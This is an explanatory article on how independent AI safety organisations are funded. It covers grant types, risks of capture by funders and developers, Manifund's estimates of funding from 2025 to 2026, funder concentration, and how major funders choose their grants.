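# Funding independent AI safety organisations: grant-making models, scale and dependence on funders

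## What independent AI safety organisations are and how they are paid

AI safety is the study of how advanced artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Some of this work is done by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The rest is done by universities, government institutes and a group of mostly small organisations, many of them charities, that no developer owns. These organisations have little to sell, so most depend on grants. A few large donors supply most of the money and therefore largely decide which organisations exist. Who pays also matters to readers of the organisations' work, because an outside check on a powerful company is of little use if the company, or somebody with a stake in it, can soften the result.

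### The kinds of organisation

Technical research groups look for ways to make AI systems safer or to detect when they are unsafe. One example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of people losing control of AI systems, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

Third-party evaluators test a developer's models or check its safety claims from outside. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits upwards, and investigates incidents. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Developers often summarise such tests in a system card, the document they publish with a new model.

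Policy and advocacy groups work on laws, standards and public opinion. According to Longterm Wiki, a database whose entries a language model checks against their sources, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was funded in 2025 by two philanthropic funders, allied governments and individual donors, and its own staff control what it publishes. Under American tax law, a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts may lobby only within limits, so groups that lobby heavily take another legal form and have to find donors who will give without the deduction.

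Training programmes bring new people into the field, and the organisations that run them can also both receive and make grants. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), BlueDot Impact began as a training organisation in 2022 and started making grants at scale in 2026. It also receives grants from Coefficient Giving (until recently called Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in the field.

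### Why people want the work done outside the developers

A company that assesses its own product has a stake in the result. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) treats this conflict of interest as one of the main difficulties in deciding who should design tests of AI models. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, a grant-making fund's statement to donors, adds that outside researchers may find it easier to dissent, and that companies prefer research suited to their own strengths, neglect alignment theory, and support established researchers more readily than beginners. The fund was raising money for this kind of independent work. Its point about dissent has held up better than its account of what developers neglect, which dates from about 2023.

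Most third-party evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), so they can hardly judge whether a company's internal safeguards suffice. Some tests are also too expensive for them to run. When OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make its open-weight model gpt-oss, it asked outsiders to review its method rather than repeat the experiments because few organisations beyond the major laboratories have the necessary infrastructure and expertise, as it explained in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Evaluators who want to learn more must ask developers for more access, and this need creates much of their dependence on developers.

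Legislators have begun to require outside checks on AI developers. SB 315, an Illinois statute of July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the statute as requiring the developer to "retain" the auditor, which ordinarily means that the developer hires and pays the auditor.

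### Where the income comes from

Philanthropy is their main source of funding. The money comes through foundations, individuals, pooled funds that combine several donors' money, and donor advisers, who find and recommend grants for wealthy people but leave the final decision to them. Some donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account to which they give assets irrevocably. They get the tax relief immediately and can recommend grants later. METR lists nearly all of these types of funder among its supporters.

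Governments pay through grants and contracts. METR earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office for technical assistance, and the UK's AI Security Institute is also among its funders. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. That comparison includes money for national institutes, which spend part of their budgets on their own staff, so it does not show that governments have become the main funders of independent groups. The post also notes that venture capitalists, who expect a return, have invested in safety start-ups.

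AI developers also pay some of these organisations. OpenAI offers all its third-party assessors direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and says that no payment depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR refuses fees, and its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that it had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations.

METR accepts support in kind as free tokens, the units developers use to meter the use of their models. Other organisations also accept support in kind. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists on its *Financial Transparency* page a gift from OpenAI of access to ChatGPT Pro and Codex, with an estimated value of $120,000 in March 2026. Early access to an unreleased model is harder to record in accounts because it has no market price, but an evaluator may need it more than cash.

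### Types of grant

The form of a grant determines who chooses the work. A general support grant leaves the choice to the recipient, while a project grant pays for one agreed piece of work. A request for proposals gives the funder more control, because it names the subjects before anyone applies. A single funder may use several forms with the same recipient. For example, Coefficient Giving has given the research institute Epoch AI general support, a computing budget, and separate money for a data centre tracker, according to Epoch AI's *Funders* page. The table lists the common forms. Its examples are as described by Manifund as of 1 November 2026, unless the row names another source.

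| Type | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General support | The recipient may spend the money on anything within its mission | Coefficient Giving's three-year grant to BlueDot Impact (2025) |
| Project grant | The money pays for one agreed piece of work | Coefficient Giving's grant for the data-centre tracker (Epoch AI) |
| Seed grant | The money starts a new project or organisation | BlueDot Impact: $20,000 to $200,000 over 6 to 12 months |
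| Rapid grant | A short form and a quick decision, for small sums | BlueDot Impact: up to $20,000, in five days on average |
| Career transition grant | The money supports a person moving into the field | BlueDot Impact: up to $200,000 |
| Speculation grant | One of about 40 people with a personal budget approves a fast grant outside the fund's main round | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Regranting | A funder gives individuals a budget, from which they make grants on their own judgement | Manifund's regrantors |
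| Request for proposals | The funder publishes its subjects and invites applications | Schmidt Sciences' call on safety among multiple AI agents, which closed in August 2026 |
| Prize | The funder pays for a result | Survival and Flourishing Fund's prize for inspections between frontier developers |

### Capture and conflict of interest

The word "capture" comes from the study of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's definition, "the process through which special interests affect state intervention in any of its forms", and explains that capture usually happens because an industry has more resources than the scattered public and more reason to use them. *Brainrot* (2026) extends the term to regulators who serve any special interest group, not only industry, in place of the general public. Capture can work through "intellectual, ideological, or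 political forms of dominance" as well as money, a phrase that *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) takes from earlier scholarship.

Capture usually refers to regulators. Independent safety organisations do not regulate anyone, so here it means a shift in an organisation's findings, agenda or public positions towards the interests of those it depends on. A conflict of interest is a tie that could bias a judgement, whether or not it does, so it can exist without capture. For example, an evaluator who owns shares in the company she tests has a conflict of interest even if her report is fair.

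An organisation can deal with a conflict of interest by declaring it or taking the person off the job, and METR undertakes to disclose in its reports any conflicts it cannot mitigate. But such declarations will not reveal that a group whose members hold no shares and take no fees has gradually come to see the world as the developers do.

### Four routes of dependence

Direct payment is the most familiar route. OpenAI's rule that no fee depends on a result addresses the crudest form of pressure within a single contract, but not the pressure to win the next one. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when companies can choose between them, because leniency may win repeat business. This pressure is greatest for small organisations, and Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, warn in particular about assessors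 that come to rely on regular contracts from one company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states that evaluators currently "depend on company goodwill" and sets the goal of a system in which their access and finances stay secure whatever they find.

A second route is through donors whose wealth consists of shares in an AI company. They can give through a foundation that has no formal link with the company, but a finding or a law that hurts the company also reduces what they have left to give. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the risk that donations from an AI company's workforce become the main income of the organisations meant to oversee that company, and compares this to regulatory capture. It does not report an actual case. Some organisations refuse donations because of this risk. METR, for example, accepts none made by employees of frontier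 developers or at their direction.

Access and computing form the third route, and an organisation that refuses all fees can still receive them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether a provider can withdraw a resource at its own discretion. They class a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers, and credits from a provider as only partly under its control. Across twelve African evaluation projects, they found that evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the resources to run them were at most partly independent. This follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to continue without a provider's consent. The distinction between money an evaluator already holds and credits a provider can withdraw is still useful.

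Access also comes with limits on what assessors can publish. Contract terms that OpenAI published in November 2025 require assessors to get its written approval before publishing research, and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. OpenAI says this is to protect confidentiality and check facts, but the published clause does not limit its grounds for refusal. The terms that the evaluator Apollo Research announced a year later, for a team working inside OpenAI, restrict OpenAI more. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the arrangement but judged it well short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

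Careers are the fourth route. Evaluators and developers hire from the same small pool, and Barnes writes that METR has to compete directly with developers for staff. Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who come from an AI company may still hold equity they cannot yet sell, and that assessors may later take jobs at companies they once assessed. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on evaluators and company staff who share friends, professional networks and schools of thought about AI risk, which could leave the whole field with the same blind spots.

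### Capture by a funder and capture by a developer

A developer has a commercial interest in mild findings, quick approval and light regulation. It can also put pressure on an evaluator during a project, for example by revoking a login or refusing to clear a draft. If a developer captures an evaluator, the damage should appear in the evaluator's reports on that developer's products.

A philanthropic funder has a view of which risks matter and which remedies work, but usually has no product under test. It acts on that view mostly by choosing whom to fund and whose grants to renew, so its influence should appear first in which questions a field studies. An organisation that depends on a donor who fears catastrophe has some reason to find signs of it, so the pressure does not always favour leniency. Funders can also react quickly to what grantees say. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing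 Fund withdrew a grant recommendation three days after announcing it, citing the recipient's public statements. Where a philanthropist's money is stock in an AI developer, grantees risk capture by both the funder's views and the developer's commercial interests.

### What would count as evidence

When a developer pays an evaluator and the evaluator reports that the developer's new model is safe, the fee may have softened the report, the developer may have chosen that evaluator because its methods tend to produce mild results, or the model may simply be safe. Philanthropic funding raises the same difficulty. A foundation that worries about loss of control will give to people who already worry about it, so the two would agree even if the money had changed nobody's mind. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces the evaluations cited in system cards back to the evaluators' funders, some of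 which are developers that the evaluators help assess. This shows that financial ties exist, but not whether they softened the reports.

Evidence of an effect on findings has to show a difference, such as one between a draft written before a developer's review and the published version, or between the verdicts of paid and unpaid evaluators with the same access to the same model. Factual corrections would have to be excluded first, since a review that removes errors also changes the text.

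Judging whether funding led an organisation to drop topics requires a record of its agenda before and after the money arrived, and preferably the same record for similar organisations that did not receive it, because research fashions change for many reasons. A group that began with its funder's money has no earlier agenda to compare, and its agenda may match the funder's exactly without having shifted. The only sensible comparison is then with groups the funder turned down.

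Withheld criticism is the hardest form of funder influence to document because it leaves few written records. Evidence of it can come from contracts that forbid publication, internal messages, and testimony from former staff. If a grantee openly criticises its funder, that is some evidence that it is not withholding criticism, but only on the subject it spoke about.

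## How much money there is: the evidence of grant databases

Nobody keeps official accounts for AI safety as a field. The fullest current count is the bulletin by Manifund, a platform where donors fund publicly posted projects. Its edition of 1 November 2026 covers thirteen funders and draws on published grants, job notices, private messages and some guesswork. By its estimates, they gave about $566 million in 2025 and will give about $1.85 billion in 2026.

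### Funder by funder

The amounts in the table are Manifund's, and the totals are simple sums.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 2025: grants on its public lists. 2026: forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Estimate, from a statement about grants still in preparation |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 2025: money directed, partly through advice to donors. 2026: a target since taken offline |
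| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 2026: upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Target; over $60M mobilised by August 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Recommended grants |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | 2025: estimate. 2026: private communications |
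| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | 2025: announced awards. 2026: estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Grants to 1 November, extended to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | One year's share of a €50M pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Donations on its platform; 2026 extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | 2025: grants by its predecessor, the Long-Term Future Fund. 2026: estimate |
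| Total | $566M | $1,852M | |

The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving, $409 million, combines two public lists as they stood on 15 October 2026: $324.3 million from its Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million from a fund for opportunities in global catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's own post of September 2026, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, instead reports $351 million committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding. That description does not mention policy, and Coefficient Giving's AI governance team directed over $140 million in grants in the same year, according to its job notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. If the $351 million excludes all of that team's grants, the AI total for 2025 was about $490 million. If it includes them, the bulletin's figure is probably too high, perhaps because the second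 list contains grants on other risks.

The $1 billion for 2026 has a similar problem. The job notice gives "around $1 billion" for AI and biosecurity together. The bulletin takes its figure from Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the governance team. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), he expected about $1 billion for AI alone from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, plus money from other donors. By September Coefficient was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, and it separately reported more than $150 million for biosecurity. The bulletin's forecast therefore looks more likely to be low than high.

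The figure for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, rests on much weaker evidence. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme concerned, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* in June 2026 that the Foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants. The programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. According to Manifund, the Foundation had still not published a list of these grants by 1 November. Manifund also cites a report that the Foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes by late September. Safety grants of $250 million in 2026 would exceed that total.

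The zero for 2025 excludes the $40.5 million that the Foundation awarded to 208 community organisations that December, which was not for AI safety (OpenAI Foundation, *Update on the People-First AI Fund*). In 2024 the Foundation gave about $7.6 million in total, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026), including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley, on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

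Longview is mainly a donor adviser, so most of the money it directs belongs to other people. Its own figures for the money it directed in 2025 range from over $50 million, in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, to over $75 million, in a later job notice. Both totals cover all its causes, including nuclear weapons. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, but disbursed only $11.1 million.

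Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also funds animal welfare and work on reason and democracy, so its "up to" $100 million is a maximum for all these causes, not just AI safety. Astralis pools money from over a dozen donors and works mostly on Europe and Asia. Manifund found the Astralis total and Longview's 2026 target in archived job notices and hiring pages, as neither figure appears on the organisation's current website.

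### Growth since 2015

Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took the subject seriously, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). No single series of funding figures runs from that year to the present, so the table below combines two early estimates, by the Centre for Effective Altruism for 2017 and by the careers charity 80,000 Hours for 2019, with later figures from the funders and Manifund.

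| Year | Field | Coefficient Giving (commitments) | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9M | | |
| 2019 | about $40M (effective altruist money only) | | |
| 2023 | | | $33M |
| 2024 | | $168M | $41M |
| 2025 | $566M (thirteen funders) | $351M | $35M |
| 2026 | $1.85B (forecast) | over $1B (forecast) | $64M |

Estimated funding for the field rose about sixtyfold between 2017 and 2025, but the two estimates used different methods, so only the order of magnitude is reliable. Coefficient's own figures are more consistent. By those figures, its grantmaking roughly doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

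AI has also taken a growing share of Coefficient's budget. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, quoted by Longterm Wiki, put its spending on AI safety up to 2024 at about $336 million, or 12% of all its giving. Coefficient's own figure for 2024 alone would be half of that total, so the analysis probably counted fewer kinds of grant. Even so, the increase is large. According to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), Coefficient expects to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, and AI should account for around half.

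The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals changed little for three years, then rose sharply in 2026, when Moskovitz joined Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the fund's second donor.

### How the records mislead

Public lists omit very large grants. Manifund found that Coefficient's database lacked three grants, totalling about $240 million, that Coefficient had itself announced: $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into the field. The two public lists showed $287 million for 2026 up to mid-October, which is less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Anyone who relied on the lists in October would have concluded that Coefficient's giving was falling.

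Public records also leave out some grants. The chief executive's letter reports $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 across more than 200 grants, but the public list for the entire AI fund has 189. Small funders' records are incomplete too. The Long-Term Future Fund made about 823 grants between 2017 and its closure in August 2026, and its public database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million.

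The bulletin's table omits some funders. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, made eight grants worth $7.08 million in 2025, more than two of the funders in the table gave. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports over $1 million from one fund in six months, and the Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists two grants totalling $450,000 for dialogues between scientists from different countries. Adding all of these would hardly change the total. Government money, which the table also omits, might change it more.

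Recorded grant dates can also change. The 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic-risk opportunities fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in two weeks of autumn 2026, and Manifund infers that Coefficient moves grants between years or categories after publishing them. Multi-year grants also distort annual comparisons. The $25.6 million that Coefficient awarded BlueDot Impact in 2025 covers three years, so a list that assigns the whole sum to 2025 overstates BlueDot's funding for that year and understates it for the next two.

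Some money appears in the databases twice. Coefficient's money for BlueDot can reappear as BlueDot's own grants, and the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, a new pooled fund. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, nearly a third of the platform's $6 million. That matters when judging Manifund's size, but it is only 0.3% of the field's total. Manifund warns that rows overlap but considers the overall effect small, which seems right for 2025.

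Recipients' announcements offer a partial check, but adding them to the funders' totals could count the same money twice. The research organisation FAR.AI reported over $30 million in commitments during 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. Its supporters included Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so most of this money is probably already in the bulletin's table, and some of it may not be paid for years.

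Funders' forecasts of their own giving have been too low in some cases and too high in others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to recommend $14 million to $28 million in its main round of 2026 and recommended $63.13 million. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but Manifund could find little sign that the money had been given out, and the plan no longer appears on the foundation's website. Coefficient's chief executive warned in March 2026 that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

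Manifund has tried to fill some of these gaps with Trace, a database of individual grants. *Announcing Trace*, the August 2026 launch post, gives its size as $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants from over 700 funders. By 1 November the database had grown to $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants. Trace combines funders' lists with American tax filings and recipients' disclosures, so it can include grants that funders never published.

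Trace also contains a good deal of guesswork. An AI system assigned most of the labels that separate AI safety from other causes, and Manifund cautions that they may be wrong. For funders that publish little, Trace includes a single estimated total. For example, it lists an estimated $47 million in lifetime giving for the Tactical Opportunities Fund but itemises only 9% of that. Trace is therefore useful for finding out who funded a particular organisation, but much less reliable for measuring how much the field received in a given year.

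### Funder concentration

Coefficient's share of the bulletin's total is 409 divided by 566, or 72%, for 2025, and 1,000 divided by 1,852, or 54%, for 2026. The largest share alone ignores how the rest of the money is divided. Economists often use the sum of squared shares, known as the Herfindahl–Hirschman index:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each s is one funder's share of the total. H equals 1 when a single funder supplies everything and 1/n when n funders give equal amounts. For 2025, Coefficient adds 0.722², or 0.522, to H, Longview adds 0.011, and all the others together add 0.008, so H is about 0.54. For 2026, Coefficient adds 0.292, the OpenAI Foundation 0.018, Longview 0.012 and the rest 0.008, so H is 0.33. Dividing 1 by H gives the number of equal funders that would produce the same concentration, which is about 1.9 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026.

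This improvement depends heavily on forecasts. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis supply $650 million of the $852 million that Manifund expects from funders other than Coefficient. If the OpenAI Foundation completed only the $130 million of grants it described in June, Astralis stopped at the $60 million it had mobilised by August, and Longview and Macroscopic gave only as much as in 2025, Coefficient's share would be 67% and H about 0.47. The field would then be only slightly less concentrated than in 2025.

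The concentration of funding also affects organisations that Coefficient already supports. According to Muehlhauser, groups that Coefficient rates highly can still be short of funds, partly because they want more varied funders and cannot find enough of them.

### Tracing the money to its donors

These calculations treat each fund as a separate source, but a donor can give through several funds and a fund can have several donors. Good Ventures holds Moskovitz and Tuna's charitable wealth, while Coefficient researches and recommends the grants, according to Observer's survey of technology philanthropists. Moskovitz also supplied $29.03 million (46%) of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, and Lightcone Commons announced about $5 million from him for its first round.

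If the $1 billion for 2026 comes wholly from Good Ventures, as Muehlhauser's wording implies, these additions bring the couple's total to about $1,034 million and their share to 56%, against 54% for Coefficient alone. Regrouping Tallinn's money in the same way, including the $10 million he offered Lightcone Commons on condition that others matched it, raises H from 0.33 to about 0.35. Moskovitz's gifts to other funds are too small beside Good Ventures to change the field's concentration much. They matter more to an organisation that applies to the Survival and Flourishing Fund to depend less on him, because nearly half of that round was his money, even though different people judged the applications.

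The same calculation lowers the couple's share for 2025. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all causes that year, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, according to the chief executive's letter, which does not break down the outside money by cause. If outside donors provided about a fifth of Coefficient's AI funding, as they did across all causes, Moskovitz and Tuna supplied 58% of the bulletin's total. They supplied about 37% if all the outside money went to AI, and 72% if none did. Any claim about how far the field depended on the couple in 2025 therefore needs the breakdown by cause.

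### Comparison with the developers' money

Philanthropic funding for AI safety is still small compared with the AI industry. OpenAI's finance chief said the company's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, Sherwood News reported. At that rate, OpenAI would take in as much in about ten days as the thirteen funders gave that year.

A comparison with the developers' own spending on safety would be more informative, but the figures are hard to find. Zaremba writes that AI companies are "investing substantial resources in model safety" but gives no amount. A company that published its budget would also have to define safety spending, because training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell.

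Companies' contributions to outside researchers are easier to count. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed computing power that it valued at $250 million, over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, but computing time cannot pay salaries. Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, pledged $5 million in September 2026, part of it as those experts' time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that frontier developers founded, set up a safety fund of "$10 million+" in October 2023. That fund had distributed most of its money by the end of 2025 and now appears to be winding down, according to Manifund.

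## How foundations, donor advisers and pooled funds choose grants

Coefficient Giving supplied nearly three quarters of the money in Manifund's count for 2025, so how it chooses grants matters more to independent safety organisations than how any other funder does. Its own employees find grants, investigate them and follow them up. Longview does similar research for the donors it advises, and some smaller funds leave the choice to a handful of people. Two funds have taken money from AI companies and had somebody else select the grants.

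### Coefficient Giving: a foundation with specialist staff

According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, a grant normally starts when an investigator, the employee who will handle it, comes across a promising person or organisation and arranges a conversation. An investigator who wants to go further writes a short memo for a manager or another senior colleague, who can raise doubts before the organisation spends time on detailed paperwork. Some teams skip the memo, most often for renewals of about the same size and for proposals that came through an open call.

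If senior staff agree, the investigator asks what the organisation plans to do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how it would use larger or smaller sums. This stage typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time, or four to six months for complex and multi-year grants. The investigator then sends a fuller memo to senior leadership, who usually decide within a week or two without hearing from the applicant again. Some senior staff can recommend grants from a small discretionary pool without the standard approval.

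Coefficient calls the result a conditional approval because it generally does not pay grants itself. It recommends them to its own grantmaking entity or to an outside partner, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. That organisation then carries out legal checks and makes the formal decision. Over 99.5% of conditionally approved grants have gone ahead, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. In 2024 the median wait between approval and payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 40 for foreign nonprofits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign universities. An ordinary grant to an American nonprofit should therefore take two to four months from the start of the investigation.

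Coefficient Giving does not require written reports unless the law does, as it may for grants to individuals, companies or lobbying projects. For most grants, the investigator asks for an update about every six months, by telephone or with a form. A renewal requires a new investigation, which concentrates on progress since the last grant. A grantee that depends on renewal therefore has good reason to keep its investigator's respect. When Coefficient decides against renewing, it often funds one more year at the same level. That practice is described in a guide that seems to be meant for farm animal welfare grantees, so AI groups may not get the same terms.

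Organisations that no investigator has noticed can apply through open calls. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient, published a *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research. In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, which offers founders of new AI safety organisations from $200,000 to more than $200 million. It automatically discards submissions that look as if an AI wrote them. On 1 November 2026 Manifund listed two open calls, one for building the field and one for programmes and events on catastrophic risks, with decisions due within three months.

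The 99.5% figure shows only that donors rarely stop a grant that staff have approved. Donors may still influence individual grants earlier, because an investigator who knows what the main donors dislike can drop an idea after the first conversation without any outsider seeing it. Donors other than Good Ventures receive recommendations monthly, quarterly or yearly, according to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, and Coefficient chooses which ones to send each donor.

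Coefficient Giving publishes many of its grants, with exceptions where publication could put somebody at risk. Its communications staff draft each grant page and the investigator approves it, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*. The grantee sometimes sees the draft and suggests corrections. By 2025, however, Open Philanthropy had stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with partner organisations, so outsiders have to find out some other way whether an investigator is a friend or former colleague of the grantee.

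### Longview: research for donors who decide

Longview starts with a longlist from its own researchers and a network of experts, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*. Staff first ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, how able the key people are, what would happen without the money and how the project might fail. They then resolve the open questions, set the budget and write down concrete predictions. Longview recommends a grant if at least two staff members consider it exceptional. This rule suits Longview's preference for risky grants with large possible benefits, because requiring general agreement would tend to exclude the most unusual proposals.

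Longview gives the donor a written report that includes the best case against the grant, the predictions and a monitoring plan. If the donor approves, Longview checks the recipient's governance and registration, and the money comes from the donor's foundation, a donor-advised fund or one of Longview's own funds. Staff later ask, among other things, whether they would make the same grant again. Longview does not state how long any of this takes. It occasionally runs requests for proposals, but Manifund found none open on 1 November 2026.

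Donors have more direct influence here than at Coefficient, because each can turn down a recommendation. Longview Philanthropy also offers a call to people who give more than $100,000 a year, to match them with grants that suit their interests and background, such as their region or industry. A good project that suits nobody's interests may therefore wait longer for money. Longview's private Frontier AI Fund avoids this problem because its donors let Longview's staff choose the grants.

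That fund is open only to donors giving over $100,000. Longview Philanthropy is closing its public fund. It explains in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that running such a fund well takes sustained attention, while its own advantage lies in advising major donors.

Longview tells donors that it looks for projects the largest funders are unlikely to support fully, which should make it a useful second opinion for groups that Coefficient has turned down. But the two are not entirely separate. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — General Support* records a grant of about $4.02 million towards Longview's operating costs in December 2023. The grant does not show that Coefficient influences Longview's choices, but it did give Longview a reason to stay on good terms with Coefficient.

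### Pooled funds run by a few people

Astralis does not take unsolicited requests, but it publishes an email address for ideas. In its first 18 months it gave more than $30 million to over 15 grantees, an average of about $2 million each, so it mostly backs organisations large enough to spend that much. It reports that no single donor dominates its fund, and it refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which makes pressure from any one donor less likely. Manifund's profile lists twelve staff and six board members, but not which of them approve grants.

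The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is smaller still. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, founded it in 2023 to fill urgent gaps quickly, and Manifund estimates its staff at about one full-time person. The fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, close to one a week. It has no application form, and its website had only a "Coming Soon" notice on 1 November 2026. Manifund suggests that applicants post a proposal on Manifund's platform, where the fund made 28 grants worth $2.77 million in the first ten months of 2026.

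A fund of this kind can decide faster than Coefficient. But a donor who wants to influence a grant has only one person to persuade, and an applicant whom that person misjudges has nobody else at the fund to ask. Zhang also sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' programme on trustworthy AI, and his fund helps fund the Alignment Project. An applicant to all three may therefore meet some of the same opinions, although Zhang's is only one of several at the other two.

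### The Alignment Project: company money in a government-led fund

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on making AI systems behave as people intend. Researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits in any country could apply, normally for £50,000 to £1 million. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host organisation, which prevents many newcomers, including most doctoral students, from leading a project. The fund also pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, but a new nonprofit may have no reserves to pay salaries in the meantime.

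UK AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants sent a short expression of interest by 10 September 2025, and AISI planned to shortlist applicants within a week. AISI researchers called Research Sponsors judged the expressions of interest on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the ability of the team. Each shortlisted applicant then spent several weeks improving the proposal with a sponsor. AISI kept sponsors off the final assessment panel so that they would not argue for proposals they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decision.

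The first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI shortlisted 101 of them, about one in eight, and the fund supported 60 of those, about three in five. AISI's own researchers did the shortlisting from expressions of interest, so they had more effect on the outcome than the independent panel. The timetable put the decisions in November 2025, but the government did not announce the awards until February 2026.

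OpenAI announced its contribution of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) in the same month. That is a fifth of the £27 million total, enough to pay for about twelve projects of average size. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, and only allowed the fund to support more projects that had already passed review. This is plausible, because outside experts had reviewed the proposals before OpenAI publicly joined.

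The rules would have allowed OpenAI a larger role. Each funder may score full applications by its own criteria, and funders other than the British government may set different terms in their grant agreements. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services had backed the fund since its launch, so they could have scored applications during the assessment, and OpenAI's promise not to interfere does not cover them. AISI's account of the round mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board but no scores from funders.

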